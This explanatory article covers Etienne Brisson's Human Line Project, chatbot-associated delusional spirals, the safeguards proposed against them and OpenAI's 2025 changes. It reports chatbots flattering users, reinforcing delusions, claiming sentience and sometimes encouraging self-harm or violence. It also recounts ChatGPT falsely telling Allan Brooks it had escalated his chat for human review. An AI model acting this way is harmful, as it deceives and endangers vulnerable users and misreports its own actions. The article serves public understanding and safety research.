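# Etienne Brisson on chatbot safeguards and OpenAI's mental health changes

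## Who is Etienne Brisson, and how does the Human Line Project work?

Etienne Brisson is a Canadian entrepreneur from Trois-Rivières, Quebec, who founded the Human Line Project in March 2025. The project supports people whose mental health has suffered during heavy use of AI chatbots, collects their accounts, and presses AI companies to change how their products behave. Many of the accounts concern ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Brisson was 25 when he started the project. He had dropped out of university and made his living flipping houses, coaching businesses and running crews of student painters. He had never worked in technology or psychology, and he readily tells interviewers that he is not a therapist.

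The press usually calls these cases "AI psychosis". The term is not a diagnosis, and it refers to delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions (false beliefs that survive contrary evidence), hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and grand ideas. Karthik Sarma, a resident in psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco, says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that he prefers "AI-associated psychosis", because the shorter term implies that AI directly causes the illness. The label may also be too broad. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 reported cases and found clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought, according to Scientific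 American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

Members of the Human Line Project mostly use the word "spiral". A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build a false belief together.

### How a chatbot can feed a false belief

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, comes largely from training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't ensure that what it writes is true. A second stage of training then rewards some replies over others. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that this training rewards models for responses people like, and people tend to like agreement. In BetaKit's *Mila researchers target "AI psychosis" amid concerns about chatbots' mental health impact*, Simona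 Gandrabur, who heads the AI Safety Studio at the Quebec research institute Mila, adds that developers optimise some models for engagement, which can also produce sycophancy.

One flattering reply does little harm, but the harm builds because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. Suppose a user wonders whether he has found a new kind of mathematics, and the model calls the idea promising. Both remarks are now part of the text the model works from, and a natural continuation treats the discovery as real. The user takes this more confident reply as a second opinion, though it mostly repeats his own idea, and he asks something bolder. Morrin describes the result as "a sort of echo chamber for one".

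Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found a common pattern in such cases. Users begin with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects, where the loop of validation begins. Pollak thinks that memory of past chats, personalisation and emotional expressiveness all affect how strongly a chatbot shapes belief, and that developers can adjust each of these. Psychiatrists learn to challenge a delusion gently rather than validate it, and to guide the patient back to reality.

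Longer conversations don't make every model more dangerous, though. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested five models in simulated conversations that grew steadily more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on, because the extra context helped them recognise a user in crisis. This difference between models is roughly what one would expect if the danger comes mainly from training.

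### The founding case and the first questionnaires

Brisson came to the subject through his own family. In March 2025, a relative with no known psychiatric history announced that he had built a sentient AI, capable of love, on top of ChatGPT. It was called AlisS. Within a week the relative had cut off everyone in the family except Brisson, and he then spent 21 days in a psychiatric hospital. He kept writing to the chatbot from the ward, and its replies still contained promises of loyalty. One message read "I will never leave you," according to screenshots described by Patriquin (2025) in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. Patriquin believes Brisson's view of chatbots comes almost entirely from this episode. It includes the two things Brisson stresses most, isolation from family and the absence of earlier illness.

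Brisson looked for help and found very little. He wrote two questionnaires and sent them to people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recalls messaging about 25 people in the first week and getting around ten answers, six of which involved a death or a hospitalisation. Another version of the story has six out of eight. He launched the project at the end of March, while his relative was still in hospital. Dupré dates the founding to the summer of 2025 in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, but the March date fits Brisson's own account.

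### What the project does

The best-known part of the project is a support group on Discord, a platform for text channels and group calls. It grew out of a Reddit chat among four people, including Allan Brooks, an Ontario recruiter. During three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, Brooks had come to believe that he had made a dangerous mathematical discovery. He later became the project's first employee and is now its community manager.

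At first almost anyone could join, and people still deep in a delusion posted long, often AI-generated texts about it or argued with members who doubted them. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before granting access. New members then write an introduction. Reading other members' introductions seems to help in itself, because the stories are so similar. For example, a user who thought a chatbot had chosen him for a unique mission finds dozens of people who believed they had the same one.

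Friends and relatives have their own channel because someone who has just come out of a spiral may still speak of the chatbot with reverence, which is hard to hear for a person whose marriage has just ended over one. Most other channels and one large weekly call are open to everybody. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes four online meetings a week, with about 20 people attending, and members who are available around the clock to talk to anyone tempted to return to a chatbot. The group had around two dozen active members in July 2025, nearly 200 that November and about 400 when The Hustle profiled it in 2026.

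The moderators present this as peer support and say that it does not replace therapy. It is hard to judge whether it works. Moderators and members told Dupré that the group had kept several people from having a breakdown, but Brisson and Brooks both said that they had most success with users who had already begun to doubt. Some of those users would presumably have recovered anyway. Brooks finds mathematical and scientific delusions easier to break than spiritual ones, since it is possible to disprove a claim about encryption but not one about God. He gets emails from people who recognise their own delusion in his story, and about as many from people still in a spiral, who tell him that he was never deluded and had been onto something.

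Beyond the Discord group, the project's staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for accounts of harm and send out questionnaires on whether the person has lost a job or gone to hospital, whether they believe the AI is conscious, and how their behaviour has changed. The project then directs people to counselling, puts them in touch with lawyers or journalists, and helps them share their stories and data with academics, including the Stanford researchers behind a 2026 study of chat logs.

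By November 2025, Brisson and the Human Line Project's vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, had put $65,000 of their savings into the project, and they expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year, Patriquin reported. About 15 employees and volunteers worked on it then. Brisson later told The Hustle that proceeds from his earlier businesses could fund the project for roughly another year and a half, after which it would need a new source of revenue.

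### What the case counts can show

The project's tally rose from 59 cases in August 2025 to more than 240 in November. In March 2026 the project said it had helped 357 people, a slightly different measure. The tally was 376 self-reported cases in the investigation that the Pulitzer Center published in April 2026. The latest available figure, from a BBC report in May that Hiru News reprinted, is 414 cases from 31 countries.

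These are self-reports from users or people close to them, and the project found some of them by searching for people who had already described a chatbot delusion in public. In the first week, Brisson received ten replies, and six described grave outcomes, a rate of 60%. If none of the 15 or so people who didn't reply had suffered anything comparable, the rate among everyone he contacted would be 24%. Neither figure can be applied to ChatGPT users in general, because Brisson contacted these people after they had posted about a delusion. The growth of the tally doesn't measure frequency either, because each round of press coverage brought in people who had not known that the project existed.

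The counts also can't establish cause. A questionnaire has no comparison group, and a person who was becoming ill for other reasons might spend more and more time with a chatbot. Sarma gives the example of a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania rather than its cause, and heavy chatbot use could be a similar sign.

A collection like this can reveal patterns. Brooks sorts the delusions he meets into scientific, spiritual and persecutory ones. Morrin's team, working from 17 reported cases, found revelations about the nature of reality, belief in a sentient or divine AI, and romantic attachment. The two lists partly overlap. The project's members also describe similar experiences with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so the problem does not appear limited to one company. These patterns can help researchers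 decide what to look for in chat logs and developers decide what to test, even without the total number of users needed to calculate how common the delusions are.

### From documented harm to government rules

Brisson expects the project to document harm first, the documented cases to reach the courts next, and governments eventually to impose guardrails on the companies. He starts with the courts because he thinks they will act faster. He told The Hustle that the policymakers, lawyers and academics he approached in 2025 knew of the problem but lacked proper research, and that regulating a new technology takes decades. The project has already talked with lawmakers in Canada and the United States as well.

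In the month his relative fell ill, Brisson contacted Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington. The Human Line Project later referred people to her, including Brooks, who is among the plaintiffs now suing OpenAI. The organisation that gathers the cases therefore also helps to find plaintiffs, and its community manager is one of them. The accounts may still be true, but this is a reason to have researchers with no stake in the litigation check them.

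Brisson says his first reaction to his relative's breakdown was that "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of civil suits by many people over the same product. He compares chatbots with cigarettes and cars, which companies rushed out without safeguards or regulation while blaming the victims. The comparison is reasonable as a forecast of how the politics might go, but weaker as a claim about proof, because the case against cigarettes came to rest on decades of studies comparing smokers with non-smokers, and research on chatbots has barely begun. Unlike smokers, chatbot plaintiffs have a word-for-word record of what the product did, but even a complete record doesn't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

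Brisson also compares chatbots to cults. He told Patriquin that they isolate users from family and friends by persuading them that they are brilliant or right. Some members of the support group also liken their recovery to leaving a cult. Isolation recurs in the accounts and was present in the founding case. Cults have leaders who want followers, but a chatbot could isolate users without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A model that has learned to agree will tend to agree with the user over a doubting spouse or parent, simply because the user is the one typing. If so, the remedy lies mostly in training and product design, and it does not depend on proving bad intent.

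### Does it happen to people with no prior illness?

At a Mila conference in January 2026, Brisson said many people who experience AI psychosis had no prior mental health concerns, and he called for an end to the stigma about who it affects, BetaKit reported. Psychiatrists disagree about how far to accept his claim about prior mental health.

The best single case in its favour comes from the Danish psychiatrist Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually turned to discussing personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced the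 belief. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

Sarma is more doubtful. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or vulnerability, though he adds that nobody knows for sure. He thinks it possible that some patients would have had an episode anyway, and that the chatbot made it worse or brought it forward. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department there, takes a middle position. He says psychosis often starts when someone already vulnerable experiences a trigger, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, and that a chatbot might be another such trigger.

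Much of the disagreement depends on what "no history" means. Sarma and three colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis before her delusions emerged during chatbot use. She did have depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took stimulants, and had mental illness in her family, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. Her case supports Brisson's claim if "no history" means no earlier psychosis, but not if it means no earlier "mental health concerns", the phrase in BetaKit's report of his talk.

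Hospital records don't settle the question either. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) searched the records of a large American medical centre for psychosis patients whose symptoms had worsened through interactions with AI. Dolan (2026) reported in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61% of these patients were having their first episode. This fits Brisson's claim, since those patients had no earlier psychosis. It fits Sarma's view equally well, because everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode, and a vulnerability often goes unnoticed until then. The study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

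People with no previous psychosis, and apparently some with no psychiatric history at all, have developed delusions during heavy chatbot use, so a modest form of Brisson's claim holds. There is no good evidence yet for the stronger version, that it could happen to anyone. The difference matters less for designing safeguards, because if the vulnerability shows itself only in the first episode, neither the user nor OpenAI can know beforehand who has it, and a safeguard reserved for people with a diagnosis would have missed both Østergaard's patient and Brisson's relative.

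## Which safeguards has Brisson asked for, and would they work?

Brisson himself makes two broad requests of companies, that they study their models before releasing them and that they tell users plainly what a chatbot is and where it fails. More specific safeguards, such as software that detects a user in distress, come from the project's list of values and from researchers who have worked with its members. There is fairly good evidence that these safeguards address real failures, but little evidence that they would prevent a delusional spiral, because the studies of harmed users describe what went wrong and don't test a remedy.

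*Lost in the loop* (Lee, 2025), written for the telecoms company TELUS, summarises the project's four stated values. Informed consent should help users avoid unhealthy patterns of use. Emotional safeguards are refusal layers, which stop a model from answering certain requests; harm classifiers, which label messages as risky; and "emotional boundaries", which presumably means that a chatbot shouldn't act as a lover or soulmate. Transparency concerns the companies' research and development. Ethical accountability means holding those responsible to account when users come to harm. The list doesn't specify how long a conversation is too long, or what should happen after a classifier flags a message.

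Brisson gave more detail when he testified before a committee of Canada's House of Commons on 26 January 2026. He compared chatbots with drugs, which companies test on rats before humans, and said that "studies have to be done before the technology is launched" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He also said that companies should show the limits of their models and admit what they do not yet understand (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026). He did not ask for distress detection, session limits or crisis referral.

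Part of what he asked for would cost very little. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and testified alongside Brisson, said OpenAI had not tested whether ChatGPT would reinforce whatever users said. Such tests were well known, and Adler had run them for less than a dollar. A cheap test can show that a model flatters users, but it can't replace the kind of trial required for a drug. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from the project's website in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Brisson supplied the data and was a co-author. Among the reports that gave the length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. A trial that followed users for that long would take longer than many models stay on the market.

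### What the Stanford chat logs contain

Brisson also told the committee that research on emotional harm needed funding and still rested on hypotheses rather than real data. Two months later, a team led by Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model was known. Brisson told Patriquin (2026), in *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*, that the project had referred 12 of the 19 people.

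The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a language model to check every message against the definitions. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one figure in the paper and more than 80% by another. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion, a wide category that includes talk of an AI "awakening". By a narrower measure, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

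These rates are for people who had already come to harm. The team excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. This matters most for the sycophancy figure, because the category includes summarising what the user has just written, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. Such summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. It is therefore unknown how much more flattery these 19 people received than anyone else. OpenAI supported the work with a gift and free use of its models, and Google also gave credits, though the findings are unfavourable to OpenAI.

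Brisson told Patriquin that the results showed "what The Human Line has experienced writ large" and did not surprise him. That is to be expected, since most of the participants came through his project. But the study provides the chatbots' exact words, while the project's questionnaires relied on people's memories.

### Distress detection

The project asks for harm classifiers, and both Adler and the Stanford team want companies to use something similar. A classifier is often a second model that reads the conversation alongside the chatbot and scores each message for risk. The product reacts when a score passes a chosen level, perhaps by changing the chatbot's reply, showing a helpline or alerting staff. Moore and colleagues built a similar tool for their research. It reads a message and the three before it, then gives a score from 0 to 10 for each kind of message. For signs of harm, the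 team counted only scores of nine or more.

Two of the researchers checked every message that the tool had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85%) but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%), even after many rounds of revision to stop the tool mistaking role-play for real intent. They did not check the unflagged messages in the same way, so the number it missed is uncertain. Errors like these would matter more in a product with hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom are not in crisis.

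Delusions are harder to detect than suicidal thoughts. When pairs of clinicians read the reports for Morrin and colleagues, they agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A user's claim to have discovered something new is not by itself a sign of illness. A detector for spirals would have to follow a conversation over days. It might work better if it monitored the chatbot rather than the user, because counting replies that describe an idea as historic is easier than judging whether the user is deluded.

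The obvious objection to searching messages for signs of illness is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and such a search can feel like surveillance. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). The objection is weaker if the check is purely automatic, since a company's computers already process every message to answer it, but much stronger if an employee reads the chat or the company contacts somebody else. A reasonable compromise would keep the first response inside the conversation and reserve human review for apparent danger to life, under rules that users can read beforehand.

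Organizations other than the chatbot companies can also provide detection. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* describes filters that Mila, the Quebec research institute, is developing to run outside the model. The filters check a user's message before it reaches the chatbot and the reply before the user sees it, and they can block, reword or redirect either one. Safeguards inside a model tend to weaken with long and intensive use. A separate filter should be less prone to this, because it doesn't have to keep the conversation going.

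Mila plans to review the filters after a year to see how many cases of distress they catch and how often they raise a false alarm. The examples it gives are requests for help with suicide and messages encouraging suicide. Filters trained on those examples may do little for someone who wrongly believes they have made a mathematical breakthrough. A chatbot company would also have to agree to install the filters.

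### Limits on very long sessions

Brisson did not raise session length in his testimony, though the project's aim of preventing unhealthy patterns of use could cover it. The clearest request comes from Adler. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he suggested gently nudging users to end long chats and start new ones. A product could count messages or hours and suggest a break, which would give the user time to sleep and talk to somebody else. It could also close the conversation at a certain length and open an empty one, so that the model responds to the user's idea without the earlier flattery in the text it works from.

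OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. The median conversation in the Stanford logs had 14 messages, but the average works out to about 82, so some very long conversations must account for much of the message total. A limit of 200 messages, for example, would not have affected most conversations, even among these 19 people.

The rest of a conversation was also longer after a romantic message from either side, on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was longer after a chatbot had claimed to be sentient too, apparently by more than half. Moore told Patriquin that one begins to think the chatbots have "discovered the strategy" of talking about such things to keep people there. The data also fit the opposite explanation, that users who are already absorbed stay longer and draw out more of these messages, and the paper allows for both.

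A new chat helps only if nothing carries over from the old one. ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in April 2025, and Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms in their reports began between that month and September, though they note that growing use of chatbots could also explain this. Some of the Stanford participants wrote elaborate messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one chat to the next. A forced reset could also backfire with the newer models that Nicholls tested, which became safer as they had more context from the conversation.

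Adults may also reasonably object to a company deciding how long they can talk to a chatbot. Someone writing a novel may need a very long chat, and a lonely person may simply enjoy one. A reminder that users can dismiss respects that choice, but a person who hasn't slept for days will probably dismiss it. OpenAI could let people with a psychiatric diagnosis choose a stricter limit in advance, but only 52 of the 95 people who reported their own harm to the project mentioned a diagnosis. It seems fairer to increase the restrictions the longer someone chats, from a reminder to an overnight pause, though this would still annoy some people who are well.

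### Honesty about what a model is

Brisson has asked for this measure more directly than the other three. He told the committee that users aren't warned that a chatbot will hallucinate (produce plausible but false statements) or that "it is trained to say what we want to hear". He put the hallucination rate at 28.4% without giving a source. The rate varies with the model and the question, so no single figure could be right, but his point about flattery doesn't depend on one.

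A notice on the screen is easy to add, but users can easily ignore it. Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from claiming sentience or expressing romantic or platonic interest in users. Companies would do this mainly through training, with a filter on outgoing messages as a backup.

The logs partly support the stricter version. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Morrin and colleagues found delusions in 102 reports, and the most common theme, with 47 cases, was belief in a conscious AI. Brisson's relative held the same belief, and Brisson told the committee that the chatbot had encouraged it by claiming to be conscious. The chatbot would have undermined a printed notice by repeatedly contradicting it.

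A ban on affectionate or sentient characters would take role-play away from the many adults who enjoy it with a chatbot and know what they are doing. Moore and colleagues counter with the case of a participant who began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. One case is a weak reason to restrict fiction for everyone, but it better supports a narrower rule that a model should drop the role and answer truthfully when the user sincerely wants to know whether any of it is real.

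But it is hard to tell sincere questions from play, or to check automatically whether a chatbot is being honest. The Stanford tool's agreement with human readers on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was 0.08, barely better than chance. The human readers' agreement with one another was only 0.45.

### Crisis referral

Neither Brisson's testimony nor the project's four values mention crisis referral. The Stanford researchers do ask for it, and want clear rules for what happens when a user shows tendencies towards self-harm or violence, Stanford HAI reports. In a product, a classifier or the chatbot's own training would trigger a reply that gives a helpline number, advises the user to call the emergency services, or suggests contacting a trusted person.

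The chatbots in the logs did this unreliably. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%, although another passage of the paper gives the second figure as 17%. The number of messages is small, and a few users may account for many of them.

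Even referring everybody to a helpline might not be enough. Many participants went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and Moore and colleagues conclude that helpline numbers may not work for everyone. They suggest that trained responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation, but this option intrudes most on privacy.

A chatbot that shuts down as soon as someone mentions suicide could also do harm. Moore and colleagues cite clinical research finding that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients. A user who confides only in the chatbot and gets a stock reply may stop mentioning such thoughts. Shutdowns could also endanger users who believe that the chatbot is a person. Several participants feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and this fear appeared to feed delusions about AI developers.

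Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, reportedly came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 he wrote to the chatbot that he planned to "spill blood". Nolan reports that the safety filters activated and the chatbot told him to seek help only after its first replies had appeared to encourage him. Police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

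The best alternative to an abrupt refusal is probably for the chatbot to refuse help with methods or plans, keep talking about the feelings behind them, and make the referral as part of that conversation. This approach fits the clinical research, but neither Moore and colleagues nor Morrin and colleagues compared it with a flat refusal, so the harm from refusals is still unmeasured.

### How the measures would have applied to Allan Brooks

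Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025 ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours. Adler studied all of it and published his analysis that October. The conversation began with a question about pi, and before it ended Brooks was trying to warn the US National Security Agency about his supposed discovery.

Brooks's 300 hours over three and a half weeks averaged about 12 hours a day, so almost any session limit would have taken effect within the first few days. It might have got him to sleep, and ChatGPT might have assessed the mathematics more critically in a new chat. Something similar eventually worked when Brooks put precise technical questions to a different model, Google's Gemini, and used its answers to get ChatGPT to concede that none of it was real.

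Honest replies could have helped even earlier. According to Longmore's *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, Brooks says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for "reality checks" and that the answers reinforced the delusion. ChatGPT should have told him that a chatbot's agreement proves nothing and to show the work to a mathematician. A safeguard probably had the best chance of working then, because he was still asking for checks.

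A detector that looked only for talk of suicide might well have missed Brooks. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of noticing that ChatGPT was "over-validating" Brooks, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Adler had left the company by then, so he was judging its systems from outside. OpenAI did not dispute this in its statement to Nolan, but said that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress.

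Once Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through ChatGPT, which replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that when Brooks asked for proof, it made a further claim about an automatic moderation flag. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to start a human review. This failure should be easier to fix than most, because OpenAI knows which functions ChatGPT has. It could train the model not to claim others, and it could give users a real way to report a conversation.

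Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chats. The replies were largely generic, with advice about personalisation settings. Adler recommends having staff trained to handle such reports. Brooks was already asking a human being for help, so staff could have referred him without using a classifier or intruding on his privacy.

His escape through Gemini also bears on the worry that users will leave a strict chatbot for a laxer one. Asking a second chatbot can help a user who has doubts, but models differ enough that a user who wants agreement may well find one that agrees. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, so changes at OpenAI alone could reach most of the known cases. However, the most attached users are probably also the most likely to leave. Rules that bind every company would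 give them fewer alternatives, but would be hard to enforce on models that people download and run on their own computers.

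## What did OpenAI change in 2025, and how did Brisson respond?

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic April update, added reminders to take breaks, replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model and planned to route distressed users to more careful models. Some of these changes resemble what the project and its allies wanted, but none limited how long a person could talk to ChatGPT. Brisson's clearest response was to refer users to lawyers. He said little in public about the changes themselves, and the only comment found in English-language coverage on a specific OpenAI announcement is one remark about the April update, though he may have said more in Quebec's French-language press.

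### April: the withdrawn update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

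OpenAI had tested the update before release, though not for sycophancy. A small group of users liked the new version, while some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI went with the users' preference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in this trial were also more likely to return to the chatbot every day. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. Brisson later requested similar pre-launch testing in Ottawa, except that under OpenAI's promise the company would still judge its own results.

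The withdrawal did not get rid of the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks asked his first question about pi on 6 May, about a week after the rollback. Brooks's lawyers write in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that the "purported rollback did not stop what happened to Allan".

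### Was Brisson's relative using the withdrawn version?

Burg and Dorman (2025) paraphrase Brisson in *AI-Induced Delusions Are Driving Some Users to Psych Wards, Suicide* as saying that his relative was probably using the sycophantic version before OpenAI withdrew it.

The dates rule this out. Patriquin reports that the relative came home in mid-April. The hospital stay lasted 21 days, so it must have begun around the last week of March, about a month before the update existed.

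The relative's breakdown followed weeks of conversation, so a version of GPT-4o even earlier than the late-March one probably started it. OpenAI released the late-March version on 27 March, according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), and paying users got it first, as Neowin reported in *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025). That version may have written some of the affectionate messages he received on the ward.

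The error makes the problem look smaller than it was. Brisson's relative fell ill before the update, which lasted less than a week, and Brooks fell ill after it, so withdrawing the update in April did not solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman was already getting puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

### August: break reminders and GPT-5

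On 4 August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short in "recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called such cases rare and said that it was developing tools to detect distress. These tools would resemble the harm classifiers that the project asks for. In Brooks's case, the signs were clear. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, he told ChatGPT on 19 May that his brother thought he had "some sort of mania", and ChatGPT assured him that he was neither manic nor delusional.

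OpenAI introduced break reminders the same day. During a long session, users see a box with a note that they have been chatting a while and a question about whether this is a good time for a break. In OpenAI's illustration, the two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminder is milder than the nudge towards a new chat that Adler later suggested, and users can dismiss it with one click, so it does not limit the session. OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before the box appeared.

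The Wall Street Journal wrote about the problem that week. Slashdot's summary of the article, *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*, mentions the project but includes no reaction from Brisson to the new measures.

OpenAI released GPT-5 three days later, on 7 August, as Sternlicht (2025) reported in *Here’s everything in GPT-5 that’s new and different*. The company later said the model had cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o.

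Outside testers also found an improvement. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition. But it missed harmful patterns over a longer conversation, where delusional spirals develop. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

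Many users hated the cooler tone. Burg and Dorman report that one user on a Reddit forum for people with AI companions said the change had left them "sobbing for hours in the middle of the night". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which another Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, Altman said GPT-4o would return. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to switch and preferred the older model's warmth.

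Milton sees the outrage as the best evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. It is decent evidence, though some people were complaining that OpenAI had moved them to cheaper, less capable models. Once OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, users who disliked the stricter chatbot didn't need to go to a competitor for a laxer one. OpenAI faced a dilemma, because taking away a companion overnight can hurt people who depend on it. It could have restored GPT-4o until a published end date, which would have given those users time to adjust without leaving the model available indefinitely.

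Brisson is not known to have commented on GPT-5 or the return of GPT-4o. In September he told Burg and Dorman that it was "kind of impossible" to free people from these delusions, because they went back to the chatbot and it told them to stop talking to the project. He did not say which model they were using, so we can't infer his view of GPT-5 from this. In November, Brooks's lawyers complained that GPT-4o, the older model, was still available "without adequate safeguards".

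### The admission about long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued the company.

OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to direct people who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and a directory of helplines elsewhere. It now admitted that these safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT might give a helpline number at the first mention of suicide but break its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so ChatGPT let through content it should have blocked.

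OpenAI's human reviewers looked at conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others and could alert the police to an imminent threat. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy. Neither procedure would have covered a user like Brooks, who threatened nobody and believed he was protecting the world.

The part most relevant to the project's members is OpenAI's example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT might treat this as playful and subtly reinforce it. A planned update to GPT-5 would make ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. Brooks was barely sleeping by the middle of his spiral, so such a reply might have helped him even if ChatGPT had never noticed that the mathematics was wrong.

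Brisson has made no known comment on this post either. Brooks told CNN in early September that OpenAI and similar companies were "being reckless" and using the public to test their products (Gold, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*). He was speaking about chatbot companies in general, not OpenAI's latest plans.

### September and October: routing, parental controls and looser rules

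On 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) set out the company's plans for the next 120 days. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. The alert, which combines distress detection with referral to a trusted person, would not have helped Brooks or Brisson's relative, who were both around 50.

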